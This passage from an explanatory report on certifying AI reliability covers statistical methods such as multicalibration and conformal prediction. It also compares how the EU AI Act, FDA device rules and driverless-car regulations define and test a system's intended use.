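The number of test cases needed grows surprisingly slowly with the number of groups. The insurer in the earlier example needed separate tests for each of its 40 categories of letters. Here, one photograph counts as evidence for every group it belongs to. By the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, the number of cases needed is at most proportional to

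log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Combinations of four yes-or-no features, chosen from 50, define about 3.7 million groups. By this formula, they need only about twice as many cases as a thousand groups of the same minimum size. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the requirement by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so a certifier can use it to compare plans but not to set a sample size.

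Computing time is a bigger obstacle for long lists. The basic algorithm checks every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Faster methods exist for some kinds of list, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a method that is fast for every kind of list would solve a learning problem that computer scientists consider very hard.

The algorithm also risks choosing categories after seeing the results, because each correction changes which cases it groups together next. Using new data for every correction would avoid this but would require much more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit the information the algorithm gets from the data. The algorithm submits its current prediction for a set of cases and gets a new figure only if the prediction is clearly wrong. Otherwise, the only information it gets is that the prediction is close enough. This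 limit, combined with random noise in the answers, a technique from privacy research, keeps the corrections valid for new cases.

### When two models disagree

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) use these ideas to argue that the reference class problem matters less when someone makes many predictions. Data cannot settle which rate applies to a single case that belongs to groups with different rates, such as Venn's Englishman with consumption.

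A hospital that predicts which patients will need to come back has thousands of cases. Two models might match the data in every group anyone has checked and still disagree about many patients. Roth and Tolbert show that the hospital can then use the disagreement to improve at least one of the models.

The hospital collects the patients for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than some margin, say five points. It divides them by which model gives the higher risk and takes the larger set. Suppose the first model's average prediction for this set is 30% and the second's is 18%. If 20% of these patients came back, the first model was ten points too high and the second two points too low. Because the averages are 12 points apart, at least one model would have been off by six points or more whatever the true rate had been. The hospital corrects the model that was further off for these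 patients and compares the two again. As before, each correction reduces the total error, so the process has to end.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that getting two already fairly accurate models to agree to within five points on 95% of cases would take about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases, leaving out constant factors. The estimate does not depend on how many features the models use.

Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the procedure still does not settle any single case. A patient may be among the 5% on whom the models disagree, and even if the models agree, one person's outcome cannot confirm a probability.

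Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two programs that both print "94%" on every mole photograph always agree, so comparing them would not reveal the problem with phone photographs in artificial light. The certifier still needs a list of groups to check. Two models that agree to within five percentage points can also fall on opposite sides of a 90% threshold.

### Giving a set of answers

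Conformal prediction takes a different approach. The user chooses a probability, such as 90%, and the method produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least that probability. If the system is unsure about a mole, the set may contain both "harmless" and "suspicious". (Statisticians call the probability that the set contains the right answer "coverage", which has nothing to do with the share of use covered.)

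*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A model trained on other patients predicts a single number. To turn it into a range, the doctor takes 99 patients who were not in the training data and records how far off each prediction was. She then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If it is 6 units, each new patient's range is the prediction plus or minus 6.

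If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true value. This holds no matter how the model works or how good it is, although a bad model produces wide ranges.

But the 90% is an average over patients. The ranges could be right for 95% of the patients in one group and 45% in another, if the first group makes up nine tenths of the population:

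0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor whose statements are right 95% of the time might always be wrong about patients under 25. This is possible if no more than 5% of the doctor's patients are under 25.

### Why no method can protect every individual

A patient would prefer a 90% guarantee for people exactly like them, but no method can provide a useful one without assumptions about the data. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved versions of this result. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof.

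The theorem applies when exactly the same input practically never occurs twice, as with precise measurements or photographs. Suppose a method guarantees, for every possible population and every input, that the set of answers it gives has at least a 90% chance of containing the right one. Then for any input, every possible answer, however absurd, has at least a 90% chance of being in the set. A method that ignored the data would do just as well if it answered "anything is possible" nine times out of ten and gave no answer the tenth time.

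To see why, suppose a second population is identical to the real one except that one record in a billion is one exact patient with an absurd outcome, such as a fall in blood pressure of 500 units. In the second population, this exact patient always has the absurd outcome, so the method must include that outcome at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 training records from the second population have at most a one-in-a-million chance of containing the special record, and without it they are no different from records drawn from the real population. The method must therefore include the absurd outcome in the real population too, with a probability of at least 90% minus one in a million. Making the special record rarer brings this minimum closer to 90%.

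The method fails this way in every population of this kind, including simple ones where the outcome changes smoothly with age. A statistician who assumes smoothness can do better, because similar patients then provide evidence about each other. But the guarantee then depends on how accurate that assumption is.

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, that the ranges be right for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without listing the groups. An easy way to meet it is to make the ranges right for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if all the failures fell in a group containing a tenth of the population, its failure rate would be 0.5% ÷ 10%, or 5%. They proved that no method can do essentially better, because the possible groups include every collection of patients, however contrived.

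They describe the resulting ranges as extremely wide. But if the model's errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is only about 43% wider than a 95% one, which some users could accept. The increase is larger if a few errors are very large, or if the groups can be much smaller than a tenth of the population.

### What a list of groups achieves

The theorem does not rule out guarantees for listed groups. If the groups do not overlap, the doctor can repeat the ranking procedure separately in each. Groups in which the model makes larger errors then get wider ranges. If every group has at least a 90% success rate, so does any mixture of them, and the test does not need to contain the groups in the right proportions.

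In the mole example, the system is right on 74% of phone photographs in artificial light. For its answer to include the correct label on 90% of them, it has to give both labels for some. It would need to do this for 16% of the photographs if its confidence scores identified its mistakes perfectly, and for about 62% if they were unrelated to its mistakes. The guarantee holds either way, so a buyer should also ask how often the system gives a single label.

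Small groups are a problem here too. The 90% is an average over the samples of patients the doctor might have drawn, so the rate from any one sample can be higher or lower. A formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book gives a typical fluctuation of about three percentage points with 99 patients and one point with 999. With fewer than nine patients in a group, the method can meet a 90% guarantee only by including every possible answer.

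Overlapping groups need more sophisticated methods. Barber and colleagues proposed giving each patient the widest range required by any of their groups, which is safe but often much wider than necessary. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to keep the success rate close to the target in every listed group. For a target of 90%, it is at least 90% and at most

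90% + number of groups ÷ ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population)

where n is the number of cases used to set the ranges. With 40 groups and 9,999 cases, a group that makes up 5% of the population has a success rate between 90% and 98%. With 999 cases, the upper limit is above 100% and therefore tells the user nothing. A version that adds some randomness gets exactly 90% in every group.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that Gibbs and colleagues' method produced prediction sets significantly larger than optimal. The paper proposes a different method with a weaker guarantee.

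Some methods also allow groups that depend on the right answer. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers overlapping groups of this kind. A nurse cannot use "cancerous moles" as a category, but a certifier with a labelled test set can require that the system's answers include "suspicious" for 90% of those moles. A system that labelled every mole harmless would fail this test, even in a clinic where it was right 98% of the time.

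All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the test cases, at least within each group. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that if conditions can change in any way and without warning, the available methods guarantee only an average over the whole stream of cases. Such a guarantee could still hold if a system did badly for a month after a hospital bought a new scanner, as long as better results in other months made up for it.

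### Searching for weak groups

A list of groups protects only the groups that somebody thought of, or that a program could build from the recorded features. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a model for spotting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays that scored 0.87 overall, on the same scale as the sepsis model discussed earlier. It scored 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on the patients whom doctors might not have diagnosed yet. The data had no label for drains, so someone had to look at the images and add one.

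Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification. They suggested that experts list likely subgroups in advance or look for patterns in a model's errors. They also used a program to cluster images that the model represented in similar ways, then compared the clusters' error rates. An expert still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common, because the program does not label the clusters.

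Language models can now write such descriptions. EvalTree, a method Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to describe the skill each test question requires. It arranges the skills in a tree, from broad to narrow, and searches for branches where the tested model does significantly worse. Zeng and colleagues found that training data chosen to address these weaknesses improved a model more than data chosen in other ways, which suggests that at least some of the weaknesses were real.

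Any automatic search will also flag groups whose low scores are due to chance. Suppose a program checks 200 groups of 50 cases each and flags any group with 40 or fewer correct answers. The system is 90% reliable in 190 of the groups and 75% reliable in the other ten.

| | Groups | Flagged in the search | Flagged again on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% reliable | 10 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| 90% reliable | 190 | 4.7 | 0.1 |

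On average, the search flags 13 groups, and more than a third of them are false alarms. A second test on 50 new cases per flagged group removes nearly all the false alarms but also loses one or two real weaknesses. This test needs only about 650 new cases, compared with 10,000 for the search. A certifier should therefore ask how many of a search's findings were confirmed on new data, as well as how many it produced.

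### Who chooses the groups?

The main objection to all of these methods is that they replace the problem of choosing one category with the problem of choosing a list of groups and the features that define them.

The objection is correct, but choosing a list is easier than choosing a single category. A list can include both "clinic-camera photographs" and "photographs in daylight", and with multicalibration this needs little extra data. If a patients' group thinks that the system does worse on older patients, the certifier can add that group and run the procedure again. Philosophers could not find a rule for when to stop dividing categories, but here the smallest group that the data can support sets a practical limit.

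But a minimum group size leaves some people out. If it is 1% of the population, patients with a skin condition that affects one person in a thousand get no guarantee of their own. A certifier can collect extra cases from these patients, but someone first has to decide that they matter enough to justify it.

The features are harder to fix than the list. If nobody recorded the lighting, no method can correct the predictions for artificial light unless another feature indicates it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly note that if the bank knows only which community a borrower belongs to, the guarantee does nothing for the borrowers in that community who would repay. A supplier could exploit this by leaving out a feature that identifies cases where its system does badly, so the supplier should not choose the features alone.

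Someone also has to choose which property of the predictions to guarantee. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a program that predicts the weather in two cities for ten days, a year in advance. It gives an 80% chance of rain every day in city A and 20% in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two days in B, so the predictions are calibrated in both cities. But if people cancel their plans whenever rain is more likely than not, they cancel on both of the dry days in A and on none of the eight dry days in B. Someone could instead require the average forecast for dry days to be the same in both cities, and likewise for rainy days. Except in special cases, predictions can't fully meet this requirement and also be calibrated in both cities.

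For medical tests, the two requirements matter to different patients. A patient who receives a "harmless" label wants to know how often that label is right. Someone with undiagnosed cancer is more affected by how often the system misses cancers in people like them. A certificate can report both rates for every group on its list, but the certifier still has to decide what level of each is acceptable.

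## Which categories do laws and product rules require?

For some products, the law determines who chooses the task category. The EU's AI Act calls this category the intended purpose, the US rules for medical devices call it the indications for use, and the rules for automated vehicles call it the operational design domain. In all three, the supplier writes the category down first. The rules differ in how closely anyone checks the category, how finely the supplier must break down its results, and what happens when someone uses the product for something else.

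### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety parts in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is, roughly, the company that sells the system under its own name.

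The Act's definition of intended purpose also covers promotional and sales materials, so a provider cannot state a narrow purpose in the manual and advertise a wider one. If Workado's detector had been a high-risk system, its marketing copy would have been part of its intended purpose, regardless of what the students had tested. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an accuracy figure from a different task category would not describe the system's performance in the legal sense.

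The definition sets no minimum or maximum breadth. "Sorting job applications" and "sorting typed applications in German for office jobs" are both possible purposes. Some critics doubt that anyone can test a purpose written in this way. The first purpose requires broader data because Article 10(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says data sets must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. A provider with data only from German offices would have trouble justifying the first purpose, which also covers Portuguese applications for farm work.

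### What the provider has to declare

The Act does not set a reliability threshold. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the provider to declare the level and the measure in the instructions for use. The Commission's *Article 9* page also requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. This stops a provider from lowering the threshold after a disappointing test, but it doesn't clearly stop one from redefining the system's purpose to fit the categories in which it did well.

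Two documents must describe how accuracy varies: the instructions for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) and the technical documentation for the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the accuracy that the provider found in testing, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people. According to the Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation must, as far as is relevant to the system, give accuracy both overall and for specific groups, and explain why the chosen measures suit the system. The group figures in this list are not qualified by "when appropriate", so an authority can expect a breakdown that the deployer may not receive.

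Both documents break accuracy down by groups of people, and many of the weak subgroups in earlier examples were kinds of document or lighting. Suppose a recruitment tool handles 95% of typed applications correctly but only 75% of scanned ones, and a tenth of applications are scans. Its overall accuracy is 93%. The provider must warn deployers that scans can lower the accuracy, but neither list clearly requires it to give the 75%. A breakdown by age might offer a hint. If three in ten applicants over 55 send scans, the tool's accuracy for them is

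0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89%

A deployer who saw only that figure might conclude that the tool has a problem with older people, when the problem is the scanner.

For most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. So the company that wrote the category usually decides whether its own evidence covers that category, unless an authority later asks to see the file.

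### Using a system for something else

The Act separates "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from other uses outside the intended purpose. It defines such misuse as use that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A provider must evaluate the risks of this misuse and tell deployers about the ones it knows of or could foresee. However, the required tests have to show only that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The provider of the recruitment tool might have to warn that managers will be tempted to use it for promotions, but would not have to measure how often it gets promotions right.

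Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions. If they control the input data, they must also ensure it is representative enough for the system's intended purpose. An employer that starts to accept handwritten applications may therefore have to check whether that purpose covers them.

A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose a company sells an AI-text detector to marketers, a use that is not high-risk, and a university starts using it to catch cheating in exams. The Act lists monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests as a high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The university would therefore probably need its own evidence that the detector works on exam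 answers.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 specify how the original company must then help. It must provide enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. None of this applies if the company clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

That exception gives suppliers a reason to state a narrow purpose, since they can avoid work by ruling out difficult uses in advance. Buyers may push for a broader one. In MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing expects that suppliers of general-purpose systems could compete on how limited or general their permitted uses are, as well as on performance.

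### Later dates and a missing standard

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The Annex III uses include biometrics, employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

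The Commission had proposed starting the duties only when technical standards were available. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which means the duties may begin before anyone has agreed how to measure accuracy.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* page confirms that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for a standard on accuracy. In October 2025, the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC (2025), decided to speed up the work by letting delayed standards skip their final vote if the consultation before it goes well. They were aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

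The accuracy standard looks unlikely to be ready by that date. In late 2025, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed accuracy and robustness together as the second part of a planned "trustworthiness framework". The July 2026 edition, *AI ACT and Standardization*, lists parts on logging, transparency and human oversight among the major drafts. It also lists a draft on evaluating computer vision, but none on accuracy in general. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry from the German standards body DIN, lists accuracy as the fourth part, a project that began on 4 August 2026.

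Even a finished standard may not specify how finely to divide a category. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the framework as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A standard that covers both X-rays and loan applications can hardly list the weak subgroups for each, though it can require providers to look for them.

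A provider that follows an officially recognised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority has to show that the system breaks the rules. A published standard gives this presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A separate standard on quality management passed its vote in June, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page still marked it "Not Harmonized". Without a recognised standard, a provider has to describe its own solution in the technical documentation and defend it if challenged.

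### Indications for use of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before anyone can sell them. The maker states the device's indications for use, which describe the disease or condition it diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. When the FDA clears a device, it publishes the indications with its decision.

The indications can be very specific. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and only photographs taken with one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA also warned against using the program on several groups of patients, including pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress very quickly.

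A nurse can check nearly all of these conditions before taking the photograph, whereas many of the categories in earlier sections could not be checked beforehand. The conditions also closely match the evidence. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the program recognised 87.4% of the people who had more than mild disease and gave the correct result to 89.5% of those who did not. The FDA's announcement gave the two rates separately, so readers could not mistake good results on healthy eyes for an ability to find disease.

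Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. Makers therefore have a reason to copy how the earlier device's intended use is worded, including how broad it is.

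FDA guidance from 1998 covers makers who add a specific use to a product's general use. It ranks uses by how specific they are, from a function such as cutting, to a type of tissue, to a particular organ, and finally to a particular disease or an effect on the patient's health. The more specific claim may count as a new intended use that needs its own evidence. Software for measuring shapes on lung scans, for example, is not a cancer detector just because some of the shapes are tumours. A broad clearance therefore does not automatically support every narrower claim inside it, and assuming that it does is the reverse of Workado's mistake.

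US law still lets doctors use their medical judgment to apply a cleared device to other patients or conditions, but it restricts the maker's promotion of such "off-label" use. An eye doctor could in principle run IDx-DR on photographs from a different camera, but she could not predict its performance from the published rates.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices test them on data independent of the training data and report results for relevant subgroups, defined by patient characteristics and by factors such as site and equipment. These subgroups go beyond the groups of people in the AI Act, and reporting on them would reveal both the scanner problem and weaker performance at a hospital like Michigan in the sepsis example. But these are recommendations, and makers can propose another approach.

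Public documents suggest that many devices reached the market without such a breakdown, or at least without a published one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505.

| What the public summary reported | Devices | Share of the 505 with a study | Share of all 903 |
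|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 100% | 56% |
| Results by sex | 145 | 29% | 16% |
| Results by age group | 117 | 23% | 13% |

An earlier review by Wu and colleagues, published in 2021, found that 93 of 130 devices had no public report of an evaluation at more than one site. The FDA may have seen results that the summaries left out, so these reviews measure what a hospital can find out before it buys, not necessarily what the regulator knew.

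The FDA also lets a maker submit a plan for updating the model and testing the updates, and then make those updates without a new application. The plan has to keep the device within its intended use. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider planned at the first assessment, while an unplanned change that alters the system's purpose counts as a "substantial modification".

### The operational design domain

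Engineers of automated vehicles describe the category in physical terms, as an operational design domain. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines driving automation levels 0 to 5, this domain can specify roads, weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic. Only a level 5 system has no such limits.

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a vocabulary for describing a domain. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types, junctions and roadworks), environmental conditions (such as rain, fog and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). It also defines the "target operational domain" as the conditions a vehicle is expected to meet where it is deployed. Comparing the described domain with the target operational domain gives something close to the share of use covered, which neither the AI Act nor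 the FDA's rules have a term for.

The domain of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot could be described in a few lines. In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed the system to drive on certain highways in daylight at up to 40 miles an hour, but not on city or county streets, in construction zones, in heavy rain or fog, or on flooded roads. The driver could look away from the road but had to take over when the car signaled.

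This domain is hard to call too broad, but it covers little of most people's driving. Suppose a commuter drives for an hour, spends 20 minutes in slow highway traffic, and makes half of these trips in the dark. The system could drive for an average of ten minutes per trip, a sixth of the journey. The commuter would learn this within a week, because the car would keep handing back control.

California's 2018 rules for driverless vehicles require a manufacturer to disclose the operational design domain and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself in areas outside it. The manufacturer also has to list common conditions, such as snow, fog or wet roads, in which the vehicle will not drive itself or cannot do so reliably. A geographical limit is simple to enforce because the vehicle can track its location. A limit on driving in heavy rain is harder to enforce because the vehicle's sensors have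 to detect the rain and may fail to.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

A domain makes a safety figure easier to interpret, but buyers and regulators usually want to know whether the system is safer than a person. The answer depends on which category of human driving the system is compared with. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, regularly publishes such comparisons. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, published a peer-reviewed one in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

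Road type strongly affects this comparison. In a made-up example, people have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive equally far on both, so they average 2.5. A taxi service that uses only city streets and has three per million miles has a crash rate 20% above the human average but 25% below the human rate on city streets. Waymo's cars had driven mainly on city streets, so Kusano and colleagues left freeways out of the human figures.

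They also matched locations more closely than by county, because taxis spend their time where the passengers are. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen and colleagues, also at Waymo, calculated how much this changes the human crash rate by giving more weight to rates in the parts of each county where Waymo's cars drove most.

| County | Change in the human crash rate after matching |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 10% to 47% higher |
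| Maricopa (Phoenix) | 12% to 20% higher |
| Los Angeles | 7% lower to 34% higher |

The ranges cover crashes of different severity. In San Francisco, matching the time of day as well changed the rates by −2% to +16%.

Nearly all of these adjustments favor Waymo, which is a reason to check them but does not make them wrong. They matter more when a system is close to the threshold. A fleet with 80% fewer crashes than the unmatched human rate would have 86% fewer if matching raised that rate by 47%, and 78% fewer if matching lowered it by 7%. Waymo's reported advantage is large enough to remain under any adjustment in the table. But a fleet with 10% more crashes than the unmatched rate would have 25% fewer than the matched rate under the largest adjustment, so the choice of map could determine whether a fleet with a weaker record than Waymo's is judged safer than human drivers.

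Another adjustment accounts for unreported crashes, because Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never call the police. Federal researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this raises the human rate by about 47% (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). Without the correction, an 80% reduction would shrink to about 71%.

The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry's safety claims, has argued that such an average is too low a standard for a new vehicle. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed part of this objection using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of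 the cars explains very little of the gap. The study did not compare Waymo with only sober, attentive drivers.

Koopman also points out that 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to settle how often such cars kill people. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes deaths no more often than human drivers do. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure tests described earlier. Human drivers in the US average roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is fewer than one per 56.7 million, so Waymo's record over that distance is weak evidence either way.

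A comparison of crashes can also miss a specific weakness. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, mostly in Austin, Texas. Nobody had been hurt, so these failures did not affect the injury figures. A certifier would have found them by testing "encounters with stopped school buses" as a subgroup, with obeying the law as the success criterion.

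### Driver assistance outside its domain

Systems that only assist a driver can have limits without enforcing them. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The owner's manual describes conditions in which Autopilot may not work well, but for years drivers could switch it on in many of those conditions.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), studied 106 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in detail for a 2022 report. In about a quarter of them, the main factor seemed to be that the driver was using the system where the manual warned of limitations, such as on roads with cross traffic or in rain, snow or ice. By the time it closed the investigation in 2024, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had by then recalled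 more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings and checks.

In a fatal 2019 crash, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that one of several causes was Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla had told the board that such limits did not apply to a system like Autopilot, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

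Tesla's argument would be more convincing if drivers were good at this decision. They had to remember a limit from the manual, even though the car could identify which road it was on. As with the customer requests in the section on narrow categories, a limit that exists only in the manual shifts the blame for a failure without preventing it.

### Audits of procedures and audits of results

Some newer US laws concern the developer of a system more than any particular use of it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Someone checking compliance would compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, and the developer could pass without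 publishing a success rate for any task.

New York City law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked its results for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

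These categories are fine-grained enough to include the intersections that mattered in Gender Shades. But the ratio does not measure reliability. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 but be useless to the employer. The auditor may also pool data from several employers, so the overall ratio can be good even when the ratio at a particular firm is bad.

Both kinds of audit can be useful, but if a developer advertises that an auditor approved its AI, a buyer should ask what the auditor counted.

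### Which rules guard against which mistake?

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US medical devices | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the category | The provider, including through its advertising | The maker, subject to FDA review | The manufacturer, in its permit application |
| How finely | Accuracy for groups of people, which buyers see "when appropriate" | FDA recommends results by patient group, site and equipment | Roads, areas and weather, with no required success rate for each |
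| Outside the category | Deployers must follow the instructions, and a new high-risk purpose makes them providers | Doctors may use the device, but the maker may not freely promote this | The vehicle must not be able to drive itself outside its area |

The FDA's rules probably protect best against categories that are too broad, because an outside body reviews the claim before the product goes on sale and can demand more evidence or narrower wording, as IDx-DR's restriction to a single camera suggests. The protection is weaker for devices that use the category of an older product, and the reviews by Windecker and by Wu suggest that buyers often cannot tell whether a good average conceals poor performance in a subgroup. The text of the AI Act requires more information about groups of people, but most providers will assess their own compliance, and nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will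 interpret "appropriate".

The driverless car rules work best at discouraging categories that are too narrow, mainly because a company that narrows its own domain loses revenue. If Waymo's domain leaves out the airport, Waymo loses those fares. A medical device maker loses much less from narrow indications if doctors use the device on other patients anyway, and a provider under the AI Act can gain from a narrow purpose because it has less to prove. The Act limits this by counting sales materials as part of the purpose and requiring providers to consider foreseeable misuse.

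But making the supplier pay works only if the product can't be used beyond its limits. Tesla sold a system with limits and let customers use it beyond them, so it had little commercial reason to widen the tested range. None of the three regimes requires a supplier to publish the share of use covered. A hospital or employer that wants this figure has to count how many of its own cases fit the supplier's wording, which is possible only if the wording is precise enough to determine whether each case is covered.

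## How can a certifier turn an intended use into a testable category?

A phrase such as "reading supplier invoices" is too vague to draw random test cases from. It doesn't specify whose invoices count, whether a photograph of a creased page counts, or how many of the test cases should be photographs. Two careful testers who relied on it could disagree as badly as the two who tested the cats-and-dogs classifier.

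In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticize the draft EU AI Act using the example of a knife whose intended purpose is cutting vegetables. Its makers trained it on broccoli, ripe watermelons and a few apples, and its buyers find that it squashes crooked cucumbers and usually fails outside the kitchen. Buyers would learn more from a statement of the probability that the knife fails while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. A certifier could test that statement because it specifies where the cases come from.

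They want every certificate to rest on three elements:

1. a description of the application that is precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it,
2. minimum performance requirements that follow from the risks,
3. a statistical test of those requirements on independently drawn cases.

Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection company that sells AI certificates and would gain business if the law required such tests. Readers can judge the argument without trusting the company, since it uses only standard statistics.

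### Describing how to draw a case

Nessler and colleagues accept that no formula can list every possible input with its probability. They ask instead for a procedure described in words that engineers who know the field but did not build the system would all understand the same way. For a medical system, the procedure would include the type of X-ray machine, how staff position the patients, and the patients' ethnicity.

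The intended user matters too. A certifier can assume that a driver will notice if a car's navigation system suggests a closed road, but most users of an app that identifies mushrooms cannot tell when it is wrong.

The acceptable risk then determines the minimum performance. In traditional engineering, the probability that a part fails is usually given, and engineers calculate the risk from it. Nessler and colleagues reverse this calculation for trained models, so developers first decide how much risk is acceptable and then derive the highest failure rate they can allow.

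*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners turned these ideas into an audit catalogue. The catalogue divides the description of the application into three parts: the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and the sampling procedure.

Their example is a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts made by a particular machine. A company that owns such a machine can use the first two parts to check whether the system suits its factory, including the size and colour of its metal parts and the resolution of its photographs. The company needs the sampling procedure to interpret the accuracy figure. Suppose 80% of the metal parts are blue and the rest are red. In a simple random sample, a system that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong scores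 80%. If the testers draw equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the system got at least 60% of the red parts right.

Readers may still interpret a written procedure differently. Schweighofer and colleagues go by what an "average informed user" would understand, a standard adapted from product liability law, where courts ask what an average consumer would expect. A certifier could check whether readers agree with little effort by having two people each draw 200 cases from the same description. If one sample has twice as many photographs as the other, the description is probably too vague.

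The auditors also report mistakes they have seen in practice. Some developers intended a system for all of Europe but trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Others simulated difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so neither the training data nor the test data included the real conditions.

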